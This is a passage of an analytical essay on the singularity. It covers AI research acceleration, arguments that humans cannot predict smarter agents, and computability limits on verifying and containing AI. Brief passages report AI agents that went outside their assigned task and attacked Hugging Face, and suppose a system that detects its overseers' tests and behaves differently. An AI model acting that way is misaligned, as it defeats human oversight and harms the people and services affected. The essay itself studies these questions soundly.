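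Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go and weather prediction. For chess, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Each 100-point gain in Elo rating multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a fixed opponent's by about 1.8, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad's stronger point is that anyone who predicts a thousandfold increase in intelligence should explain what the number means.

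Thorstad also finds the best-known philosophical defences too weak. David Chalmers argued that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from early computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, is weak evidence about later rounds of improvement. Bostrom suggested that an AI might improve quickly by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the library and has made only limited progress with it. This reply is less convincing, because no person has read more than a tiny part of the library.

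Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, because better AI systems also enlarge the research workforce. Suppose that each doubling in the quality of AI software doubles the amount of research the machines can do. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes 25% longer, and progress slows. If it takes twice as much work, the pace stays constant. If it takes only 1.5 times as much, each doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the last, and progress speeds up.

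Chan and colleagues describe this balance with a quantity r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, and the 1.5-fold example corresponds to an r of about 1.7. They cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

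These estimates provide some of the evidence that Thorstad asks for. But they come from a short period when people did the research, so his objection to Chalmers applies to them too. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited. They also do not know how much computing power future experiments will need, or how far developers can avoid training runs that now take three months or more.

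Growth can level off and still produce a sharp transition. A contributor to the 1998 debate noted that a simple "resistive term" removes any singularity, and that the real world always has one. The earlier growth equation with φ = 2 and g = 0.05 becomes infinite after 20 years. With resistance that stops X from exceeding 1,000, it becomes

dX/dt = 0.05·X²·(1 − X/1,000)

Starting from 1, X takes about 18 years to reach 10. It reaches 999 just over two years later, then almost stops growing. X never becomes infinite, but people living through those two years would experience a sudden break. If the ceiling were 3 instead of 1,000, people would see only a modest surge.

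Even if Thorstad is right about growth, machines could still meet all four criteria over a century or more. His argument counts against a fast transition and against intelligence thousands of times greater than ours, but the criteria require neither.

### Whether anyone could tell

A faster transition can also be dated more precisely, because the choice of cutoff matters less. Suppose one economist thinks that machines control "much of" the economy when they direct 20% of it, and another sets the cutoff at 50%. Their dates for the transition will be 15 years apart if the machines' share rises by two percentage points a year, but only about 16 months apart if it doubles every year.

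The evidence will probably arrive late in either case, because companies use their new research systems internally first. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much of their research is done by AI systems and how quickly their algorithms improve. Control is harder to observe, because official records may not show whether anyone still checks a machine's advice. The first possible outcome Vinge listed in 1998 was that the singularity does not happen, "or is not recognizable".

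### Claims that the threshold is near or past

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman claimed that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He based this on problem-solving and wide deployment, arguing that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways and that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT. He also described the use of AI in AI research as an early form of self-improvement, though he admitted that daily life had changed little. Since an event horizon is a point of no return, his claim is best read as a prediction that superintelligence is now bound to come, not that machines already control much of economic or social life.

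Clark (2026) made a narrower claim in *Automating AI Research* in May. He reluctantly put the chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The prediction concerns ability in a single field, and a system that fulfilled it could still be confined to one laboratory. Lermen (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and cautions that such statements come from commercial laboratories.

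Pachocki and Clark also co-wrote the September paper by Chan and colleagues, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. At that threshold, the feedback loop becomes strong enough to produce a dramatic acceleration. Machines could cross it years before the Singularity, while people still controlled the economy. Like More, Chan and colleagues accept that bottlenecks could limit the effect of even generally superhuman systems.

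The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* also warns that companies have an incentive to create hype, but adds that Hinton and Bengio, who do not work for the leading AI companies, both expect superintelligence in as little as five years. In any case, hype doesn't convincingly explain the September paper, which recommends that governments consider limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow and prepare ways to pause particular research projects. These measures would restrict the companies that employ some of its authors.

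Toner and colleagues describe two interpretations of the growing use of AI in AI research. Some observers see the beginning of the feedback loop that Good described. Others see ordinary tools for work that people still direct, like the programming languages that replaced machine code. AI now writes a large share of code, but that fits both interpretations. A better test is whether equally large advances in AI take less and less time as machines do more of the research, after allowing for any increase in staff and computing power.

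## The argument that humans cannot predict a better problem-solver

The usual argument that people cannot foresee what follows the Singularity is that if they could predict what a better problem-solver would do, they could do it themselves, so it would not be better than they are. Whether this makes the future unknowable depends on which things people cannot predict.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

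Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to design a treatment for a disease that no doctor can cure. The doctors may be able to predict that the patients will recover without being able to predict what treatment the system will propose. Or they may be unsure whether the patients will recover but still have a useful estimate of the probability, such as 70%. They would know less if they had no reason to think recovery more likely than death. In the worst case, no trial, record or theory could ever give them such a reason.

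In the 1998 debate about Vinge's essay, Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and pointed out that a prediction need not be certain. It only has to rate some futures as more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. By this standard, Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world with Dominant AI, though he accepted that predictions might become much less reliable.

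Bostrom used the name Unpredictability for the strong claim that knowledge of the world after the Singularity "cannot be had". An argument for this claim has to rule out every method of forecasting, including untried ones, but showing that people cannot name a machine's next action would rule out only one kind of forecast.

Probabilities are easy to produce, as Yudkowsky has pointed out, but they may be worthless. If a chess player has 37 legal moves, a forecaster who knows only the rules can give each a probability of 1 in 37. These probabilities are accurate in one sense, because exactly one of the 37 moves will happen, but they do not help the opponent prepare a reply.

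Even this method needs a complete list of possibilities. The rules of chess supply one, but nobody has a list of what AI systems might do to a society. Someone who divides the possible futures into good and bad starts with a 50% chance of a good one, while someone who divides them into good, mixed and bad starts with a one-in-three chance.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) suggests measuring unpredictability as Bayesian surprise, which is how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. When the forecaster learns which of 37 equally likely moves the player chose, the change is log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. If she gave a player a 99% chance of winning and that player wins, the change is only about 0.015 bits. An event she gave zero probability, perhaps because she had never thought of it, would produce infinite surprise. She can avoid that by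 reserving some probability for events she has not thought of, but this will not help her work out what they are.

### The novelist's problem

Vinge ran into this problem as a young writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence, appeared in the March 1966 issue of *Analog*, according to Author Wars' *Bookworm, Run!*. He never wrote the obvious sequel, which he called the "important" story, about the first amplified human. He once tried something similar, but John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, quotes Vinge's recollection of how the rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

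By 1993 Vinge thought that his whole profession had the same problem. Writers who tried to imagine in detail what technology might do had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years in the future. Galactic empires might once have seemed to belong to minds beyond the human, but Vinge wrote that even interplanetary ones now did, and he described this limit as an "opaque wall across the future". He had also heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

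Campbell's objection is mainly about actions. A novelist has to put the character's brilliant plan on the page, so the plan cannot be better than one the novelist could think of. Writers can partly get around this by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, or by working out the solution to a crime first and adding the clues afterwards. These methods let an author portray a character who thinks faster than the author, but not one whose ideas the author would never have had.

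A forecaster can predict an outcome without knowing how it will be reached. A forecast that a machine will find a cure by a method nobody understands could be excellent, even though the same event would be a disappointing end to a novel.

### The argument in steps

The argument from superior ability to an unknowable future has five steps:

1. Anyone who could name the solver's actions in advance could take the same actions, and so solve the same problems.
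2. Humans cannot solve these problems.
3. So humans cannot name the solver's actions in advance.
4. What happens in the world depends on the solver's actions.
5. So humans cannot predict what happens in the world.

Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately. He applies this conclusion to specific actions, which he says people cannot predict "precisely and consistently", and does not extend it to outcomes. He accepts that people can do better than guess at random, and that they can usually predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing the steps in between.

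The word "consistently" is important because people could predict a superintelligence's easy decisions, such as its answer to two plus two. The contradiction arises only if they could predict its decisions on problems where it outperforms them.

The claim that a successful predictor could solve the problem also assumes that people can carry out the action they predict. A trading firm may know that a rival's program will buy a share the moment its price falls below £10, but still be too slow to buy first. The claim also assumes that success doesn't depend on who acts. A large army's threat may work where the same threat from a village would not.

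Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that people must predict the moves without a machine's help, since anyone with a second copy of a chess program could run it to see what the first will play. A reader of that entry objects that a person could also work through Deep Blue's program by hand. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its analysis. A fair comparison therefore gives people the same time limit for predicting the solution as for solving the problem.

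The principle also applies only to fields too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. No machine can be better than that person within the rules, so the principle does not apply.

Unpredictability also does not imply superior intelligence, though people sometimes take surprising behaviour as a sign of it. A program that picks chess moves at random is harder to predict than a grandmaster but plays much worse. The same entry describes how a system could be less competent than a human and still be hard to predict, because it searches among options that humans find difficult to handle. Most stories about programs that astonished their makers may involve systems of this kind.

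### How often people could be right

"Cannot solve" and "cannot name" are too absolute for most real problems, where a machine sometimes fails and people sometimes succeed. Yampolskiy's proof and the Arbital entries give no figure for how often people could still predict the machine correctly. Simple arithmetic supplies an upper limit, though the derivation below is not theirs. For a given set of problems, let

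- s be the share that the system solves,
- h be the share that the best unaided humans solve within the same budget, and
- a be the share on which those humans correctly name the system's exact action beforehand.

The system fails on a share 1 − s of the problems. Even if people correctly predicted its action on every one of those failures, they must also have predicted a successful action on a share of at least a − (1 − s), which equals a + s − 1. They could solve at least that share by copying their own predictions. But unaided humans are free to use this method, so it cannot beat the best that unaided humans can do. Therefore a + s − 1 is at most h, and

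a ≤ 1 + h − s

Suppose the system solves 99 problems out of 100 and the best humans solve 20. If they could predict its exact action on 30 of the problems, at most one of those actions would fail, so they could solve at least 29 problems by copying them. This contradicts the assumption that they can solve only 20. They can therefore predict at most 21 of its actions, so a is at most 0.21.

| Situation | s | h | Highest possible a |
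|---|---|---|---|
| The system always succeeds, humans never do | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The system has a large lead | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| The system has a small lead | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The system mostly fails, humans always do | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Only the top row gives the original argument's absolute conclusion. The bottom row roughly matches GPT-6 Astra's first score on Epoch AI's set of unsolved Erdős problems. The machine has clearly outdone people there, but the limit hardly restricts what they could predict, because most of the machine's actions are failures that would be no use to copy. The figure is a ceiling rather than an estimate, since nobody could really foresee 97% of a model's failed proofs line by line.

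The derivation assumes that humans could carry out the action themselves, that it would work equally well for them, and that they make the prediction without the system's help. If any of these assumptions fails, a could be higher. For example, people could perfectly predict how a robot would lift a car by its bumper without being able to lift the car themselves.

The limit also covers lists of guesses when people can check every guess in time. A mathematician who could list ten proofs, including the machine's, could run them all through the proof-checking language Lean and keep the one that passed. She would then have solved the problem, so she cannot have such a list more often than the limit allows. In medicine, testing a single drug can take years, so a doctor might have the machine's choice on a list of ten and still be unable to cure anyone. The argument is strongest in fields where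 people can check answers quickly.

*Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides from the University at Buffalo, tracks how often a chess player chooses the move that an engine lists first. Players can match the engine on many single moves because many moves are easy to find, but the limit on prediction applies to the whole game the engine plays to win. If a grandmaster guesses each move correctly 55% of the time, and the guesses are independent, the chance of getting 40 in a row is about 4 in 100 billion. Even at 90% per move, it is only about 1.5%.

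The limit applies only to predictions detailed enough to act on, such as "It will sacrifice its queen on the next move." Nobody can win a game by acting on the prediction "It will win," so the arithmetic does not limit how often people can predict results.

### Known results from unknown moves

The last step of the argument assumes that people who cannot predict actions cannot predict anything that depends on those actions. *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, contains Yudkowsky's best-known counterexample. A visitor to an unfamiliar city accepts a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot tell which way the friend will go at each junction, but can be confident before getting into the car that they will arrive at the airport.

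The arrival depends entirely on the turns, but many routes lead to the airport, so the visitor can predict the arrival without knowing which one the friend will choose. It is enough to know that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. The visitor can know this last fact without knowing any street names.

Yudkowsky gives a more exact version of the argument using chess, in which Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player watching the game can only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move on the board, and so makes the same guess for both. Believing that Kasparov is better does not change the moves this observer expects. It only leads the observer to give a higher probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

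Elo ratings quantify that belief. A player rated 800 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.99 per game, and a spectator who barely knows the rules can work this out before the game starts. As the rating gap grows, the spectator can predict the result more reliably, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to predict. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, and notes that it contradicts the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

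The result of a contest is predictable only if one side is much stronger. *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue as its main example, and the programmers knew that Deep Blue would try to win. But *Chess and Informatics* gives the score of Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov as 3.5–2.5, which corresponds to a lead of less than 60 rating points. Before the match, the programmers could not predict the machine's moves or be confident that it would win.

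A forecast of a chess game's result depends on more than the forecast of each move. Arbital shows this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each turn, an observer writes down a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is then the same for both players, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to blunder.

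A simplified game shows how this is possible. Suppose a player must choose ten times between two moves that look equally good to the observer, and one move in each pair loses the game. The observer gives each move a probability of 50%, which is accurate for both programs over many games. Deep Blue, if it is good enough, finds the safe move every time, while RandomBlue finds it half the time and so gets through all ten choices in only one game in 1,024 on average. The forecasts for single moves leave out that Deep Blue's choices depend on which move is safe.

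For the same reason, if Deep Blue makes a move that looked very unlikely, the move is probably better than any the observer considered and the opponent should worry, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake. Yudkowsky, who plays about two games of chess a year, expected he could easily beat a program that chose at random from his own forecasts of Kasparov's moves.

A reader in a later discussion of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that unpredictable steps with a predictable result are not special to intelligence. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the number of heads will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. The reader is right that coin tosses are another example, and they give a second reason to reject the last step of the argument.

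Predictions about coin tosses rely on chance errors cancelling out, while predictions about a capable agent rely on the agent correcting for whatever gets in its way. If someone replaces 1,000 of the tosses with heads, the expected total rises by 500, and the remaining tosses don't offset the increase. If roadworks close a street on the way to the airport, the driver takes another one. The visitor's forecast would therefore be the same if the friend lived on the other side of the city.

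People already make forecasts of this kind about AI. In September 2026, someone with no idea how to start a FrontierMath problem could still predict with confidence that GPT-6 Astra would solve it, because the model had solved nearly all the others in the set.

### When there is no chessboard

FrontierMath, like chess, allows such a forecast because the goal is known, the rules define the task, and anyone with the answer key can tell whether the system has succeeded, whereas a whole society may meet none of these conditions.

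Knowing an agent's goal becomes more important as the agent becomes more capable. An equally good driver who wanted to kidnap the visitor would reach a hideout just as reliably as the friend reaches the airport. If a forecaster is 70% sure of a system's goal and 99% sure it will succeed, she can be only about 69% sure of the result, unless its other possible goals would lead to the same result. A more capable system would make her more confident that it will succeed, but no more certain of its goal.

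Yampolskiy observes that in most real cases people may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Two systems could pursue that goal with equal skill and produce very different worlds. According to Arbital, however, people can sometimes identify a machine's methods without knowing its purpose. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could infer that it carried electricity efficiently, but not what the electricity was for, which might be what they most needed to know.

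The rules of chess also limit what a player can do. Yudkowsky's (2015) summary of *Cognitive uncontainability* says that a novice cannot foresee a chess program's moves but can predict its behaviour in the wider world very well, since the program will not reach out and upset the board. Arbital's longer text describes how this could change even in noughts and crosses, if a program managed to turn its circuits into a radio. It could then get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Perfect knowledge of the game would not help anyone foresee the punch. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly went outside their assigned task.

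Success is also harder to define outside a game. The rules of chess define a win, and a rating summarises the results of many earlier games, but people disagree about what would count as success for a city or a country. The first society run by superhuman machines would also have no earlier results to learn from. A forecaster would have to estimate the machines' lead over people from the machines' performance at other tasks, instead of looking it up like an 800-point gap in chess ratings. That performance may be a poor guide if their abilities are uneven.

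Even a correct forecast of success may leave out what people want to know. A forecast that Kasparov will win a chess game is consistent with a vast number of final positions, and a particular white pawn is still on the board in only some of them. Asking whether one's profession will survive the Singularity is like asking whether that pawn will survive the game. If the profession is not part of the machines' goal, knowing that they will achieve the goal reveals little about its future.

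Side effects are hard to predict for the same reason. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because the design relies on facts about physics that nobody then knew. They could correctly predict a cool house if told that a competent visitor from the future would cool it, but no one at the time could have predicted that early refrigerants would damage the ozone layer. Yampolskiy notes more generally that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and most of them are unsafe or have harmful side effects. A forecast of only the end state does not identify which of these ways will be used.

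Some parts of society are more like a game than others. A trading program's goal is profit, the exchange has rules, and the accounts show who made money. A forecaster could reasonably predict that a far better program would profit at its rivals' expense, without being able to predict any of its trades. But this forecast depends on the rivals being worse, so if every firm bought an equally good program, knowing that the programs were better than human traders would no longer help predict which firm would profit.

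Predicting what all those programs would do to the market would be harder still. One friend who drives to the airport will get there, but 10,000 friends who set out at once may cause a traffic jam that none of them wanted. Nobody could infer the length of the jam from their destinations. Many capable machines with different owners could likewise produce a result that was not the goal of any of them.

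These difficulties weaken the reply to the unpredictability argument, but they do not repair the argument itself. They show that people may lack the information for one method of forecasting, which is to reason from a capable agent's goal. Traffic engineers use another method. They count cars and measure roads, and they often predict jams fairly well without knowing where any driver is going. To establish that knowledge of the future "cannot be had", one would have to show that methods like theirs must fail too.

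## Limits on prediction from computability and the growth of knowledge

Some results rule out whole classes of forecast, whatever method the forecaster uses. They come from the theory of computation, work that treats forecasting devices as physical objects, and the philosophy of history. Writers on superhuman AI often cite them to argue that such systems are unpredictable, so it matters whether the results depend on a system being more capable than people.

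### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, Judge, existed. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs Judge to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If Judge outputs "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if Judge outputs "loops", Contrary stops.

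Suppose a program called Judge could correctly determine whether any program stops on a given input. We could then write a program called Contrary that takes a program's text, uses Judge to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own text, it loops if Judge outputs "stops" and stops if Judge outputs "loops". Judge is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what we supposed Judge could.

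Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to any property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. One such property is doubling the input. To find out whether a program M stops, a programmer could write a new program that runs M, throws away the result, and doubles its own input. The new program doubles its input if M stops, and never gives an answer if M doesn't. Anyone who could tell whether any given program doubles its input could therefore solve the halting problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the same proof for properties in general.

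Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, replaced the doubling step with an act that harms people. The new program does harm exactly when M stops, so no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running it would be harmful. They concluded that people cannot strictly contain a superintelligence, because it could run any program.

But the proof does not depend on the system's intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and eraser is in effect a universal machine. Their reasoning would therefore imply that such a person cannot be contained either.

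A very simple program can be just as hard to predict. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe stays shut forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. If an AI system proved it, anyone could predict that the safe would stay shut, so superhuman mathematics can also make things more predictable.

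### Proofs about particular programs

Undecidability rules out any single procedure that sorts all programs correctly. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that it does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and rises by 2 at every step, and the program opens a safe if the counter ever reaches 1,001. Watching the program run could never establish that the safe will stay shut. But the counter starts at an even number, adding 2 keeps it even, and 1,001 is odd, so the safe will stay shut however many steps the program runs. Computer scientists call a property that every step preserves, such as the counter being even, an invariant.

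Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of containment with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is a simple machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually stops, and leaves the most marks of any such machine with the same number of states. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the best known five-state machine left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others might have beaten it, because nobody had proved that they run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that no five-state machine that stops leaves more marks, though the general problem remains undecidable.

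Rice's theorem applies only to what a program computes, not to how it computes it, as Fox (2024) argued in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. A machine that writes a secret in its memory and then erases it may give the same output as one that never wrote it, but only the second keeps the secret from someone who can read the memory. A machine that makes good decisions too slowly to act on them may not count as moral. Rice's theorem does not show that traits like these are undecidable, though they may be for other reasons. Fox's point is a weaker objection to the main proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, which applies directly to any harmful act that a program can delay until after a harmless calculation.

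In principle, the halting theorem does not apply to real computers, because a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, which could all be checked. But one kilobyte of memory allows about 10^2466 states, too many to check in practice. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit also makes every rule checkable, but that for some programs a checker that is never wrong must run for about as long as the limit.

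Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs to measure how often the difficulty arises. Among those he could classify, only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden act, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught all of them. But checkers did much worse on programs written to defeat them, which, like Contrary, ran the checker on themselves and did the opposite of what it predicted. Only the checker that simulated the whole run was always right, and each of the faster checkers he tried was wrong about the program written against it at every time limit.

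Random programs are a poor model of AI systems, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges. But greater capability might make a system harder to predict. A chess program has no information about the people who forecast its moves, whereas a much more capable system might learn how its overseers test it and behave differently when it expects a test. The theorem does not imply that such a system would have a motive to do this, and the problem is not unique to AI, since people also deceive their inspectors.

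Alfonseca and colleagues object that proofs about restricted kinds of program cannot help with superintelligence, which would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But programmers can use a general-purpose language without writing undecidable puzzles in it. The objection is stronger in practice, because nobody knows a useful invariant for a large neural network or has an exact definition of harm to check it against. Even a correct proof covers only a model of the system, and Kang and Kim note that the model may not match the deployed system.

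*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case once the cases are complex enough. Complexity here is measured by description length, not capability. A program that prints a billion random digits needs a very long description but is no more capable than a calculator. Hasan proposes supplying a separate proof with each case, which the theorem does not rule out.

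### Forecasters inside the world they forecast

*Physical limits of inference*, by the physicist David Wolpert (2007), derives limits on any device that observes, predicts or remembers. The derivation uses only the fact that the device is part of the universe it makes claims about, so the limits do not depend on computer programs.

Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y, on U. For a history u, X(u) is the device's setup, including the question it has to answer, and Y(u) is its yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, some setup guarantees that the answer is yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

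No device can infer everything. Suppose a forecaster is asked at ten o'clock, "Will your answer at eleven be no?" She will be wrong if she answers yes, because her answer is not no, and wrong if she answers no, because it is. Wolpert (2017) concludes in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that even a deterministic universe could not contain a mind that reliably predicts the whole of its future. His earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, shows that a similar limit holds for an infinitely fast computer, for one that receives the correct prediction as part of its input, and for one that includes human beings.

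His second theorem is that two devices cannot each infer the other if they can be set up independently. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice will answer yes, while Alice has to say whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right if their answers match and Alice is right if they differ, so exactly one of them is right whatever they answer.

This theorem seems relevant to people and superhuman machines, but it does not determine which would fail to predict the other. Either the person or the machine could be right on every occasion. The same limit applies to two schoolchildren. Wolpert shows that in any set of independent devices, at most one can infer all the others, so a machine or a person might predict everyone else, or no one might.

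The theorems also concern guarantees about every possible question, and most useful questions do not refer to the forecaster's own answer. Even a forecast that changes what it describes can be correct. For example, if a published forecast of f cars on a bridge leads 900 − f/2 drivers to use it, a forecast of 600 will come true. Wolpert rejects the claim that a prediction can never allow for its own effects, and cites control theory, where engineers routinely allow for such effects.

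### Computational irreducibility

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explains Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. An automaton is irreducible if the only way to learn its state after n steps is to work through all n steps.

In the automaton called rule 110, every cell is 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless it and both its neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. Starting from a single 1, and ignoring the 0s on either side, the first six rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. The last digit of each row stays in the same column, and the pattern grows to the left.

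Some cellular automata have shortcuts for computing a later row without working out the rows in between. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. If the first row contains a single 1, the row after 1,024 steps contains just two 1s, each 1,024 cells from the original 1. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 110, which can carry out any computation given a suitable first row. A general method for telling whether a given pattern will ever appear under rule 110 would therefore solve the halting problem.

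Even so, parts of rule 110's future are easy to predict. When it starts from a single 1, the pattern gains a new 1 on its left edge at each step, the original cell stays at 1, and every cell to the right of the original stays at 0. We can therefore tell where the pattern will begin and end after a million steps without running the rule.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, found a more systematic way round the problem. They grouped neighbouring cells into "supercells", looked at the row only at intervals, and discarded some of the detail. This often produced a simpler automaton that correctly predicted the original's large-scale behaviour, and it worked for at least one irreducible automaton. *Prediction* (2010) identifies that automaton as rule 110 and compares the method with ordinary physics, where physicists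 can predict the temperature of the air in an office without knowing the chaotic paths of its roughly 10^25 molecules. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost all cellular automata can be simplified in this way at a large enough scale.

The simplification may leave out what people want to know, and someone has to find a description that works. Economists have found some for human societies, such as prices and unemployment rates. Nobody knows which would work for a society of superhuman machines, because nobody has experience with one. Irreducibility itself does not depend on superior intelligence, since rule 110 fits in a table with eight entries. A superhuman forecaster would also have to work through every step, though it could do so faster.

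### Yampolskiy's broader conclusions

Yampolskiy opens his 2019 paper with Rice's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility, but his proof relies instead on the argument from superior ability, according to which anyone who could predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make them. This argument is about forecasters who are less clever than the system they study. Rice's theorem adds nothing to it, because the theorem limits every forecaster and covers even very simple programs.

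Yampolskiy's proof supports a narrow claim, which the longer title of the 2020 journal version describes as the impossibility of "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". He draws a much broader conclusion, writing that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", although people can still aim for safer AI, and that some standard safety mechanisms will not work on advanced systems.

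This conclusion also assumes that a system is safe only if people can predict all its actions. Engineers do not hold other machines to that standard. The designer of a lift cannot predict any of its journeys, but can show that the brakes will hold if the cable breaks. If "100% safe" means that no harm could ever happen, the conclusion is also true of lifts and bridges, and the proof is unnecessary. The assumption is more plausible for a system that might find a dangerous action its designers never considered, because they could not build a safeguard against it. But the problem is then that particular action, which people might fail to foresee even if they could predict nearly everything else the system does.

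*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's objection to claims that safe AI is theoretically impossible. Such a claim, he writes, "dares to quantify over every possible mind design", so a single counterexample would refute it. He also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from saying "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy has a proof about predicting every action, but his paper gives no comparable proof about safety.

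In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy agrees with Walsh that undecidable problems will stay undecidable however intelligent machines become, but replies that a machine doesn't have to solve them to be superintelligent. Similarly, forecasters don't have to solve every case of the halting problem to predict something useful about a particular machine.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

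The philosopher Karl Popper directed his argument against historicism, which he understood as the view that social scientists can discover the laws of history and use them to foretell its course. As *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, Popper wrote in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* that his earlier work had shown historicism to be a poor method but had not refuted it. He now believed he had a refutation, which has three main steps:

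1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step is the key one, according to a discussion on Mises Wire. The usual defence is that predicting a future discovery means making it now. Someone who stated the theory of relativity in 1850 and predicted that physicists would accept it in the twentieth century would already have had the theory. Popper's own defence was closer to Wolpert's theorems. He argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it would complete the prediction only after the event.

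The usual defence applies to the content of a discovery but not to the fact that someone will make it. In 2025 a mathematician could have predicted that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, as most experts expected, and that someone would prove it within twenty years. She could not have predicted the proof itself, or any invention that depended on its details.

A forecaster can also know what other people are about to learn. An engineer who has seen a company's secret prototype can predict what competitors will discover once the product goes on sale. Popper's limit therefore applies most strongly when a whole society predicts its own discoveries, and less strongly when one group predicts another's.

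Popper ruled out forecasts of history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. He accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. His argument does not depend on superior intelligence, so it applied to the first farmers as much as it would apply to a society of machines.

### When knowledge grows faster

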